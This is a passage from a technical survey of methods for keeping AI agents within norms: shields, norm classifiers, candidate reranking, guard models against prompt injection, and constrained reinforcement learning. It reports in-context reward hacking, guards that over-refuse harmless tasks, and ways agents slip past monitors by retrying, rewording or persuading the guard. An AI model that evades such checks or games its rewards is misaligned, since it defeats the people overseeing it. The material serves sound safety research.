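Their theory also shows how accurate the world model would have to be. The estimate is reliable only if, in every state, the predicted and true probabilities of what comes next differ by no more than the allowed error divided by the number of steps. With these settings that is 0.09 / 30, or 0.3 percentage points. The number of simulations $m$ needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is then

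$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With 512 simulations and an error of 0.09, the formula guarantees the estimate with a probability of only about 75%. This is a worst-case bound, so the estimates may be better in practice, but the guarantee is much weaker than the proof for the water tank.

### Guarantees for learned shields

A shield can keep a formal guarantee with a learned model of the environment if it accounts for how little data the model has. Suppose an agent has opened a valve 20 times and no flood has followed. The simplest estimate of the flood risk is zero, but even with a 10% risk, there would be about a 12% chance of 20 harmless tries. The 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is about 14%. If the designer tolerates at most a 5% risk, the agent needs 59 harmless tries in total to bring the limit below that.

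*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields on this principle. Its method learns a range for each probability instead of a single figure, and the shield assumes the worst value in the range. In the paper's experiments, a shield built on single estimates could violate its safety limit, while the robust shield stayed within it. As data accumulates, the ranges narrow and the shield permits more actions.

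The shield also keeps a violation budget, the chance of a violation it can still allow. If the budget is 5% and an action has a 10% worst-case risk, the agent may take that action at most half the time, provided the alternative carries no risk. Taking it half the time would use up the whole budget. However, the method learns only how the environment behaves. People still write the specification, and the shield needs correct information about which rules each state satisfies.

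In Balogh's water-carrying world, the network learns the judgement itself. Balogh grades actions on a scale where 1 is best, which runs in the opposite direction to a norm score. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain before the deadline. If the agent spends one step on its own task, it harms nobody immediately, so the action taken alone gets a 1. But that leaves only one step, which is too few to replace the water and deliver it. Balogh therefore trains the network on future-aware grades, which are 0.2 for the delay and 1 for replacing the water.

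The resulting classifier made the same decisions as a shield that looks ahead, without consulting a world model at each step. In the main experiment, it caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. When Balogh trained the network on immediate harm alone, the agent missed deadlines it could have met.

A learned classifier can serve as a shield when somebody can check every case. Balogh's world has only 27 kinds of situation, the network receives an exact description of each, and the training values come from a correct model. None of these conditions holds for a norm model that reads free text. Balogh leaves even the problem of recognising a reworded request to later work.

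### Written policies as shields for language model agents

A language model agent may send emails, edit files or query a database, and its operator often has written policies about what is allowed. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies the shield from robotics to such systems. One model proposes what to do, and an observer model checks the proposal against separate constraints and can block it, ask for a new version or redirect the conversation. The researchers used this design for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils at school. They don't claim an absolute guarantee, because the system can't be sure of the situation and social norms are hard to turn into precise tests.

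Several systems go further and turn the written policy into rules that software can check. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to translate a request, such as which hospital staff may see which records, into a plan and then into program code. The code gives a definite yes or no, but there is no proof that it matches the request, since the language model may have translated it incorrectly.

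*ShieldAgent* (2025), by Chen, Kang and Li, extracts rules from policy documents and groups them by the actions they concern. When the agent proposes an action, a language model with search and code tools decides which facts hold, and the system combines the relevant rules into a probability that the action is safe. A person can inspect the explicit rules, but the facts and each rule's weight are still predictions.

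*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the original shield. A language model writes formal conditions and the code that enforces them, and a program verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the conditions. Once the proof succeeds, the code checks each action before the agent carries it out.

Suppose a pharmacy's policy allows taking goods without paying only in an emergency. A verifier can prove that the code stops the agent from taking goods without paying unless the variable "emergency" is true, but not that the variable is correct or that the policy should have only this one exception. If a language model sets the variable from a description of the scene, the shield is only as reliable as the model's reading of that description. Setting the variable from a hospital's alarm system instead would remove most of the guesswork.

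These systems also check the proposed action for rule violations without a complete model of what the agent's environment might do next. Even if their code is perfect, they may therefore allow a harmless action that leaves the agent with no permitted way to finish its task.

### What a norm classifier loses

Replacing the shield with a norm classifier removes most of what the proof relied on. The specification becomes a pattern learned from people's judgements, the state becomes a short description, and nothing represents the environment's possible responses. The classifier also misses some violations, and these add up over a long task.

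The classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues trained for MACHIAVELLI show how large these errors can be. On average, they flagged 89.6% of real violations, a figure known as recall. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and the agent attempts a violation at each of 20 steps. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

To bring that chance down to 5%, recall would have to be about 99.7%.

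Real misses are unlikely to be independent. If the agent meets the same temptation 20 times in the same words, the classifier gives the same output each time, so there is a 10% chance that it misses all 20 and a 90% chance that it catches them all. The expected number of violations is still two, as it would be with independent misses. These figures also underestimate how often an agent will get through if it keeps trying actions until one passes.

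False alarms are a problem because most actions are acceptable. Mujtaba and colleagues report that attributes such as killing and trespassing had nearly 100 positive examples against almost 20,000 negative ones. With 90% recall, a classifier catches 90 of the 100. If it correctly passes 89% of the acceptable actions, it also flags 2,200 of the 20,000. The share of correct alarms, called precision, is

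$$\frac{90}{90 + 2200} \approx 4\%$$

This combines the average accuracy of all the classifiers with the rarest kinds of violation. The individual results vary widely. Mujtaba and colleagues publish recall and F1, a measure that combines recall with precision, so precision follows from the two:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{F_1 \times \text{recall}}{2 \times \text{recall} - F_1}$$

| Violation | Recall | F1 | Precision |
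|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 96% | 0.613 | 45% |
| Deception | 85% | 0.435 | 29% |
| Killing | 94% | 0.203 | 11% |
| Trespassing | 97% | 0.134 | 7% |
| Stealing | 98% | 0.117 | 6% |
| Unfairness | 67% | 0.026 | 1% |

The classifiers for killing and trespassing do better than 4% partly because they are more accurate than average, but about nine in ten of their alarms are still false. Mujtaba and colleagues trained each classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples and favoured recall because they judged that extra caution does little harm in these games. Their method also blends the classifier's output with the agent's own preferences, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily rule out an action.

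A shield that blocks every flagged action is less tolerant of classifier errors. Suppose an errand takes 20 acceptable steps, none of which has a substitute, and the classifier has an 89% chance of passing each one. If the errors are independent, the agent finishes without a false alarm only about 10% of the time.

### Statistical bounds on missed violations

A designer who can't prove that a classifier catches every violation may still be able to limit how many it misses. Conformal prediction, which can also tell an agent when to ask for help, does this with a calibration set, here a collection of known violations that played no part in training. The designer sorts their norm scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest. The shield blocks everything that scores at or above it. If a new violation is as likely as any in the set to have a low score, then

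$$\Pr(\text{missed violation}) \le \frac{k}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of violations in the set. The reason is that the new violation is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking, and the shield misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest $k$ places. The bound holds however poor the classifier is, although a poor one will need a very low threshold.

With 100 known violations, setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest score keeps the miss rate below 5%, and setting it at the lowest score keeps it below 1%. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 violations, so with only 100 the shield can meet it only by blocking everything. The designer can also add up the risk over a task. With a 1% limit and 20 temptations, the chance of any miss is at most 20%, whether or not the misses are independent.

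The main assumption is that the violations the agent attempts resemble those in the calibration set. This is doubtful if the agent learns while the shield is on, because it will tend to keep attempting the violations that get through. Collecting new examples from the shielded agent helps, but someone has to find the violations the classifier missed, and the calibration set goes out of date as the agent changes.

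The bound is also an average over all violations. If 95 of every 100 violations are thefts and 5 are deceptions, a shield can miss every deception and still meet a 5% limit. Separate thresholds for each kind would prevent this, but each threshold needs its own calibration set, and rare kinds have the fewest examples.

The bound also doesn't limit false alarms. If some real violations score as low as 0.5, the threshold has to be at most 0.5 to catch them, so the shield will also block the emergency cabinet, which scores 0.6.

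## How do language model agents choose among candidate actions by norm score?

A language model agent can write out several possible next actions for a norm model to compare before any of them takes effect, whereas a shield checks one action that the agent has already chosen. In this procedure, called generate-then-rerank, one model scores each of $N$ sampled candidates for task progress, the norm model scores each for norms, and the system executes the candidate with the best combined score. The procedure doesn't change the agent's weights, so it works even with a commercial model that the designer can't retrain.

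### Three ways to combine the scores

Let $t$ be a candidate's task score, from 0 (useless) to 1 (very useful), and $n$ its norm score. The simplest rules are

$$\text{weighted sum: } t-\lambda n \qquad\quad \text{product: } t\,(1-n) \qquad\quad \text{filter-then-rank: highest } t \text{ with } n\le\tau$$

The table applies them to the medicine errand, with the task values divided by ten. It adds a fourth candidate, leaving the shop empty-handed.

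| Candidate | Task score | Norm score | Sum, λ = 0.2 | Sum, λ = 1 | Product | Filter, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the medicine from the counter | 0.8 | 0.9 | **0.62** | −0.10 | 0.08 | removed |
| B: wait and pay | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.58 | **0.50** | **0.54** | **0.60** |
| C: break the emergency cabinet | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.28 | removed |
| D: leave with nothing | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

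As with a reward penalty, the agent steals if $\lambda$ in the weighted sum is too small. The right $\lambda$ also depends on the task scorer's scale. If scores range from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, $\lambda$ has to be a hundred times larger.

The product avoids this problem because multiplying every task score by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged. Its best-known use was in SayCan, a robot system Google researchers introduced in 2022. SayCan multiplied a language model's estimate that a skill would help with the instruction by a learned estimate that the robot could carry it out from where it stood. Multiplication makes sense for feasibility because an action the robot can't perform achieves nothing and should score zero.

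A theft is different because it completes the errand but harms someone, which makes it worse than achieving nothing. The product can't reflect this because it is never negative. If the agent considers only A and D, the product gives the theft 0.08 and leaving 0.05, so the agent steals, while the filter and the sum with $\lambda = 1$ both have it leave. Squaring $1-n$ would lower the theft's score to 0.008 and fix this case, but the designer would again be choosing a weight.

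Filter-then-rank removes candidates that violate norms before ranking the rest, so task progress can't make up for a violation. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) uses a strict version, in which a model predicts how people will respond to each candidate and the system lists the eligible ones. The agent then picks from the list, and the output format accepts only the label of an eligible action. The environment executes an exact copy of the chosen candidate, so the agent can't reword it after the check.

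Like an action mask, a filter needs a rule for when no action passes. One prompt in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) has a small Gemma model pick the most useful option that nobody has reported as unsafe, or the most useful option overall if no safe one remains. This rule turns the filter off when every option is bad.

Many systems let a language model weigh the criteria instead of using an explicit formula. The selector in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) compares three candidates on progress, correctness, information gain, safety and compliance in a single judgement. The designer can't set how much safety counts, and the selector has to choose one of the three even if all three involve theft. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes a selector for software agents that selects only for genuine progress on the task, so it would need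 a separate norm score.

Unlike the other selector, the software selector does not receive the agent's private reasoning along with the candidate actions. Withholding this reasoning prevents a persuasive argument from swaying the choice, but it could also leave out the one fact that justifies breaking the cabinet.

### Reranking depends on what the agent proposes

Suppose each sample has probability $p$ of being both acceptable and useful. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ qualifies is

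$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| Chance per sample | 1 sample | 4 samples | 10 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 59 |

These figures are an upper limit on how often reranking can succeed, because the scorers still have to identify the good candidate. A larger pool also contains more bad candidates that might receive a misleadingly low norm score.

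The formula overestimates the chance of sampling a good action if $p$ varies between situations. Suppose $p$ is 0.4 in half of them and zero in the other half, which still averages 0.2. Ten samples then contain a good action only 50% of the time instead of 89%, and a thousand samples would do no better, because in half the situations the agent never proposes a good action such as paying.

Duplicate candidates are a common sign of this problem. An agent that always writes its most likely answer will produce the same candidate ten times, which is no more useful than producing it once. Duplicates are less obvious when the wording differs, as with "take the medicine", "grab the medicine" and "pick up the medicine", which all describe the same theft. If the norm model is sensitive to wording, the system may choose the phrase that sounds most innocent and still commit the theft.

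Designers can ask for varied candidates directly in the prompt. The prompt in *EvoBelief* (2026) requests alternatives that differ from the agent's first draft in the kind of action or the objects involved, "instead of paraphrasing one choice". It also prioritizes missing prerequisites and ways out of a blocked or repeated action. In two of the test environments, ordinary code builds the alternatives from a list of permitted commands and the objects the agent has already seen.

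Each candidate action also takes at least one model call to generate and often another to score. Running the calls in parallel saves time but doesn't lower their total cost.

### LCO: selecting, rewriting or rejecting

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reranking to counter in-context reward hacking, in which an agent, without any retraining, becomes more harmful as it uses feedback to improve its results. Earlier research found, for example, that GPT-4 wrote increasingly toxic tweets when asked to raise engagement.

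One system first has the agent's model write three to five safety constraints for the task, such as not deleting protected files, and adds them to the instruction. The agent then samples several candidate actions, and a scorer rates each one for safety. A language model adds to the pool by merging the best candidates and rewriting the worst. Finally, GPT-4o picks the candidate that best balances safety and effectiveness. If every candidate violates the constraints, the system rejects them all and halts.

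Wan and colleagues tested this in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools an agent uses. The table shows how the results changed with the number of initial candidates.

| Set-up | Runs with violations | Helpfulness | Model calls per task | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.84% | 6.71 | 4.6 | 2.56 s |
| LCO, 1 candidate | 8.57% | 6.36 | 8.2 | 4.50 s |
| LCO, 3 candidates | 4.35% | 6.52 | 24.4 | 9.30 s |
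| LCO, 5 candidates | 4.29% | 6.73 | 34.5 | 12.50 s |

About 70% of the reduction in violations occurred with a single initial candidate, when the agent had little to choose between. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from the written constraints, the rewriting and the option to reject. Using three candidates instead of one halved the remaining violations but tripled the number of calls, and using five instead of three barely changed the number of violations.

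In the main experiments, LCO reduced violations for all four models tested, from 22.2% to 7.0% with GPT-4 and from 33.1% to 6.3% with Llama-3.1-405B. Helpfulness stayed about the same. All four models were more helpful with a simple prompt that put safety ahead of the task than with LCO, but three of them committed at least twice as many violations. With GPT-3.5, the prompt matched LCO on violations and scored much higher on helpfulness (8.41 against 6.24).

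Small differences in these results mean little. The paper gives the full system's violation rate with GPT-4 as 6.99% in one comparison and 0.69% in another. GPT-4 also judged which runs counted as violations, and it may miss the same violations as GPT-4o, which selected the actions.

### Stopping the agent or explaining the problem

A guard model checks a language model agent's proposed action before the system executes it. Many systems stop the whole task when the guard flags an action, which also abandons any legitimate part of the user's request. The system can instead return the guard's feedback to the agent and let it propose another action.

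Mou, Xue and colleagues compared the two in *ToolSafe* (January 2026). Their 7-billion-parameter guard model, TS-Guard, reads the history and the proposed tool call. It writes a short analysis, judges whether the user's request is harmful and whether the call is linked to an attack, and rates the call safe, controversial or unsafe.

Most of the tests involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in settings such as banking and travel, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten scenarios, including finance and medicine. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the second is the percentage of user tasks that the agent, GPT-4o, completed.

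| Test | No guard | Stop when flagged | Return feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 56.2 / 26.9 | 1.0 / 20.8 | 1.2 / 42.8 |
| ASB, attack in the user's request | 82.3 / 12.5 | 5.5 / 2.8 | 6.8 / 18.9 |
| ASB, attack in a tool's output | 80.0 / 48.0 | 5.5 / 46.6 | 6.2 / 49.0 |

Giving the agent feedback instead of stopping it recovered all the lost task completion and let through only slightly more attacks. On AgentDojo, the agent did much better with feedback than with no guard, because the injected instructions had been distracting it from its task. The stopping version also had an extra filter for suspicious inputs, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback.

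A safety rating alone helps the agent less than an explanation of what was wrong. When Mou and colleagues gave a Qwen2.5-14B agent only the rating, 26% of attacks hidden in ASB's tool outputs succeeded, and the agent completed 52% of tasks, the same share as with no guard. With the full analysis, 7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 58% of tasks.

### Why revision differs from reranking

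In one-shot reranking, the agent writes every candidate without knowing what the norm model will object to. After feedback, it searches again with that information, so its chance of finding an acceptable action can rise. Suppose the first draft is acceptable with probability 0.2 and each draft written after an objection with probability 0.6. The chance that at least one of three drafts is acceptable is

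$$1-(0.8\times 0.4\times 0.4)\approx 0.87$$

Three independent samples would give 0.49. But if the objection is too vague to help, the later drafts are no better than the first, and the advantage disappears.

Revision usually stops at the first draft that passes, whereas reranking can compare several acceptable actions and pick the most useful. Revision therefore takes little computation when the first draft is fine, but it has to generate drafts one after another.

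Revision can also let the agent contest a false alarm. If the norm model flags breaking the emergency cabinet, the agent could propose the same action again and explain that the patient is in danger. A guard that takes the explanation into account might then approve the action. However, an agent could also use this opportunity to persuade the guard to approve an action that was correctly flagged.

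### Telling a bad step from a bad task

Sun, Zhang and colleagues reported much weaker results for ToolSafe's feedback in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (June 2026). They argue that a guard has to distinguish a harmful task, which the agent should refuse, from a legitimate task with a harmful step. The guard in their system, TRIAD, chooses between "proceed", "update" and "refuse". An update returns a structured explanation to the agent, which can revise its plan up to three times. If no revision passes, the action doesn't go ahead.

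The guard, Tri-Guard, is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Sun and colleagues collected runs from 5,288 agent tasks, had GPT-5.4 write explanations for them, and trained the guard only on explanations whose decision matched the known answer. The table shows the results for Kimi-2.5, one of their four agents, on ASB with attacks in tool outputs.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
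|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| ToolSafe | 2.9% | 10.1% |
| TRIAD with TS-Guard | 4.4% | 30.6% |
| TRIAD with the untrained Qwen model | 6.2% | 39.3% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 7.7% | 75.1% |

The last three rows use the same revision loop, so the loop alone doesn't recover the lost tasks. The untrained model tended to answer "refuse" where Tri-Guard answered "update". Across all four agents, Tri-Guard raised task completion from 41.5% without a guard to 72.7%, and the untrained model lowered it to 26.5%.

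ToolSafe's poor result is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues blame its generic hints, but the agent refused in only 41% of these runs, so many runs failed for some other reason. ToolSafe also requires agents to write tool calls as plain text. GPT-5.1 followed that format so badly that Sun and colleagues left out the combination of GPT-5.1 and ToolSafe, and the format may have hindered other agents too.

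Even Tri-Guard made agents do worse on harmless requests. On AgentHarm, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use similar tools, Tri-Guard cut the average score for completing harmful requests across the four agents from 47.8 to 13.1. The average score on harmless requests also fell, from 86.5 to 75.8, largely because the agents refused more of them.

One revision settled 93% of objections, and only 2.5% reached the limit. The checks and revisions raised the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds with a Qwen3-32B agent.

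### Reducing false alarms in the guard

A more accurate guard leaves less lost work to recover. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard on pairs of runs that are identical up to one risky step, where one agent takes the unsafe action and the other avoids it. The training data also includes harmless uses of the same tools, so the guard can't treat the use of a sensitive tool as proof of wrongdoing.

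After this first stage, the guard still flagged too many safe actions. Zheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that gives more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard is currently judging less accurately. Task completion reached 90.7% on AgentDojo and 66.7% on AgentDyn, a more open-ended test that includes shopping and GitHub tasks. These rates were 5.4 and 6.7 percentage points higher, respectively, than with the same training without the weighting, while attack success rose by only 0.3 points on each test.

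The next table compares guards on the same agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. As before, the first figure measures harm and the second measures task completion. For AgentHarm, the harm figure is a score for malicious actions.

| Guard | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 / 89.7 | 21.2 / 73.3 | 22.8 / 70.9 |
| TS-Guard | 6.2 / 92.8 | 13.8 / 70.0 | 5.4 / 58.4 |
| StepGuard | 1.2 / 90.7 | 9.3 / 66.7 | 3.4 / 52.8 |

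When StepGuard blocks a call, it asks the agent to reconsider but doesn't give its reasons. On AgentDojo, the agent completed about 90% of tasks both with StepGuard and with no guard. Zheng and colleagues didn't report a version that stopped at the first flag, so their results don't show how much the feedback contributed. On AgentHarm, StepGuard reduced the agent's completion of harmless tasks by 18 percentage points.

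A StepGuard check takes 0.6 seconds, and the checks make up about 7% of the total time for an AgentDojo task. That is fast enough to check every action, but scoring ten candidates at every step would take much longer.

### From security to everyday norms

These guards mostly look for attacks and serious harm, which makes their task easier than a norm model's in one respect. An agent loses nothing by ignoring an injected instruction, because the instruction contributes nothing to the user's request, but an agent that declines to steal from the pharmacy takes longer to finish its errand. ToolSafe and TRIAD raised task completion above the unguarded level under attack, but a norm model that returns feedback is therefore unlikely to do the same.

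A guard model focused on security can also miss ordinary wrongdoing. In one of Zheng and colleagues' test cases, an agent submitted work under another person's identity. StepGuard classified this as safe because it detected no injected instruction, leaked data or damage to the system. A norm model trained on everyday judgements might well have flagged it. LCO's tweet experiment comes closer to social norms because its scorer measured toxicity. With GPT-4, toxicity rose over successive drafts in 76% of runs without a defence and in 37% with LCO, while engagement scores kept improving.

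The revision loop would work with a norm score in place of a security rating, and the objections would probably still need to be specific. But the guard must first detect the problem. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests this with 45 computer tasks in which the request is harmless but a careless shortcut does damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the agent should do so without deleting the rest of the browsing history.

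Without a guard, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% with some damage. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added Gemini 3 Pro as a guard, with feedback and up to two retries per step. Damaging completions fell only to 33.3%, and safe completions stayed at 62.2%. The guard turned one damaging run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also halted a run that had succeeded without it. It had judged 80% of actions correctly across the whole benchmark but only 50% of those from tasks like these. When a guard approves a harmful action, the agent gets no chance to revise it.

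## What happens when norm violations are a cost with a limit?

In constrained optimisation, the designer sets a limit on norm violations, and training finds the weight that keeps the agent within it.

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which every step has a cost as well as a reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is a policy's expected total reward, $J_C$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit on $J_C$. With a norm model, the cost of a step is its norm score. Both totals are averages over many runs, so a single run can exceed the limit.

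### From a limit to a multiplier

The standard solution moves the limit into the objective, using a multiplier $\lambda$ that can't be negative. The result is called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

An agent finds the best policy that respects the limit by maximising $L$ against an imagined opponent, who sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower $L$ without end by raising $\lambda$. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the reward.

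Training approximates this contest by alternating two steps. While $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the agent simply maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, as it would with a reward penalty. Then the multiplier moves in the direction that lowers $L$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly the multiplier rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't.

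Most versions train two critics, which are networks that estimate future totals. One estimates the reward $Q$ that follows an action, and the other, the cost critic, estimates the norm violations $N$. The agent favours actions with a high $Q - \lambda N$. Because $\lambda$ keeps changing, including the penalty in the reward would make the learned values out of date after every change. With separate critics, the agent only has to combine its existing estimates using the new $\lambda$.

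### The medicine errand with a limit of 0.3

Suppose each errand involves one choice and the average norm score may not exceed 0.3. Taking the medicine from the counter (A) costs 0.9 and paying (B) costs 0.1. If the agent steals with probability $p$ and pays otherwise, its average cost reaches the limit when

$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.3, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.25$$

The best policy is to steal a quarter of the time and pay otherwise, for an average value of 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5. Mixing paying with breaking the cabinet (C) would average only 6.4 at the same cost.

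The multiplier for this policy is 2.5, the weight at which a graded reward penalty makes stealing and paying equally attractive. It is also the rate at which the agent's reward increases as the limit is raised, so raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 would let the agent earn another 0.25 points.

An agent that always takes the best option can't settle on this mixture, but it can alternate between stealing and paying. Suppose it already knows the values and scores, pays when there is a tie, and has a multiplier that starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. Each theft raises the multiplier by 0.3 and each payment lowers it by 0.1. The agent steals nine times before it first pays, and from then on it steals once for every three payments. If the multiplier starts at 5 instead, the agent pays 26 times before its first theft, but the long-run average is the same.

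### What an average permits

The best policy robs the pharmacy on one errand in four, and a better norm model wouldn't stop it. With a perfect model that scores theft 1 and everything else 0, the best policy under the same limit steals 30% of the time and breaks the cabinet 70% of the time. The limit allows a certain amount of violation, and the agent uses that allowance wherever breaking a norm gains the most reward.

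A lower limit prevents the thefts but causes another problem when the scores are imperfect. With a limit of 0.1, the agent with the faulty model always pays. Below 0.1, none of the three options meets the limit, because even paying scores 0.1. The multiplier then keeps rising until the agent prefers to leave the shop with nothing.

The limit can also apply to each decision separately. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can keep its total for a whole trajectory within the limit and still break a constraint at particular moments. Suppose an errand has ten decisions and a total limit of 1. A theft that scores 0.9 is within the limit if the other nine decisions add no more than 0.1 in total. A limit of 0.3 on each decision would rule out the theft.

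A single multiplier works poorly for enforcing limits in every state because it applies the same weight everywhere. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent tends to be too cautious in low-danger states and still unsafe in high-danger ones. They instead train a network to produce a separate multiplier for each state.

Multipliers also respond late. By the time violations have raised the multiplier, the policy has changed, and the multiplier overshoots. The agent becomes too cautious, the multiplier drops too far, and the violations return. In a network, an overshoot in one state also spreads to similar states. Zhang and colleagues add a squared penalty that reacts to a violation at once, before the multiplier has adjusted.

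π-NoCCHIO filters actions by their expected violations, which also limits each decision and needs no multiplier. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes an earlier agent by Neufeld that uses such a filter with a fixed maximum.

### A moral cost critic in Jiminy Cricket

In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) applied the Lagrangian method to the Jiminy Cricket games. They objected that policy shaping penalises an action without considering the later violations it causes or prevents. Their agent uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one network chooses actions, others estimate the reward, and a bonus for randomness keeps the agent exploring. They added a moral critic that estimates future violations and a multiplier that weighs these against the reward.

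The cost is 1 if the games' annotators marked an action as immoral and 0 otherwise. This discards the annotators' severity marks, so a murder has the same cost as dropping a bird's nest in *Zork I*, which they marked as a mild harm to others.

Li and colleagues trained each agent for up to 15,000 steps with three random seeds. In *Zork I*, *Suspect* and *Witness*, the constrained agent behaved less immorally than the same agent without a constraint. The unconstrained agent made more progress in *Zork I* and *Witness*, and the two made equal progress in *Suspect*.

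Li and colleagues then compared starting multipliers of 5 and 10 with fixed policy shaping at the same two strengths, also using the annotators' labels. Going from 5 to 10 changed immorality more under the fixed method. They present this as a test of sensitivity to the setting, not of which method works better.

The moving multiplier probably doesn't explain the result. The learning rate was 0.0001, so if the estimated cost stays within 1 of the limit, 15,000 updates can move the multiplier by at most 1.5. A run that started at 5 would end no higher than 6.5, and one that started at 10 would end no lower than 8.5. The agents may have behaved similarly because any multiplier in this range works about equally well. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, which could account for some of the difference.

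In another experiment, the agent tuned the multiplier's learning rate as it trained. This reduced immorality in *Witness* for both starting values of the multiplier, but in *Moonmist* only when the starting value was 10.

Because every cost came from human annotations, these experiments don't test a noisy norm classifier. A classifier's false alarms would needlessly raise the multiplier, and violations it missed would add no cost.

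### Safe RLHF and its cost model

Costs predicted by a trained model became common in work on chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmfulness comparisons train a cost model whose output should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The chatbot then learns to maximise the reward while a multiplier keeps the average cost at or below zero.

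Negative costs make a limit on the average especially loose, since nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of +9. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, note that the stricter aim would be to keep the cost of every possible answer below zero. This is hard to do with neural networks, so Safe RLHF and many of its successors limit the average instead.

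The average is also only an estimate from a sample of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then test the finished model on prompts they held back. The model passes only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit:

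$$\bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le d$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of $m$ test answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of those costs, and $t$ depends on the confidence required. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.3. At 90% confidence, the bound is about 0.33 with 25 answers, so the model fails, and about 0.29 with 100, so it passes. If a model fails, the algorithm returns no model.

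In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. But the guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, so the test won't catch kinds of harm that the cost model doesn't detect. The guarantee also depends on users' prompts resembling those in the test.

### A fixed penalty that switches off below the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, reject both the cost model and the moving multiplier. They argue that comparisons are a bad way to teach a model what is harmful. When annotators compare two harmless answers, they still have to mark one as more harmful, and enough such comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero.

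They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. One user asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the answer advised calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this harmless answer 0.80, while their own classifier, trained directly on safe and unsafe labels, scored it 0.05. In a larger test, people confirmed that at least 714 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF chatbot were safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 86 of those.

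Their objection to the multiplier is that its guarantees hold only on average over the course of training, whereas the developer releases one final model. They replace it with a fixed weight and a penalty that applies only above the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The pharmacy example shows how the rectified penalty differs from an ordinary one. With an ordinary penalty at a weight of 3, the agent always pays. With the rectified penalty at the same weight, it can steal up to a quarter of the time without being penalized, and beyond that the penalty for each extra theft exceeds the gain. The best policy is therefore the constrained one, with a value of 6.5. The same policy is best at a weight of 30 or 300. Any weight above 2.5 works, so the designer doesn't have to find the exact threshold.

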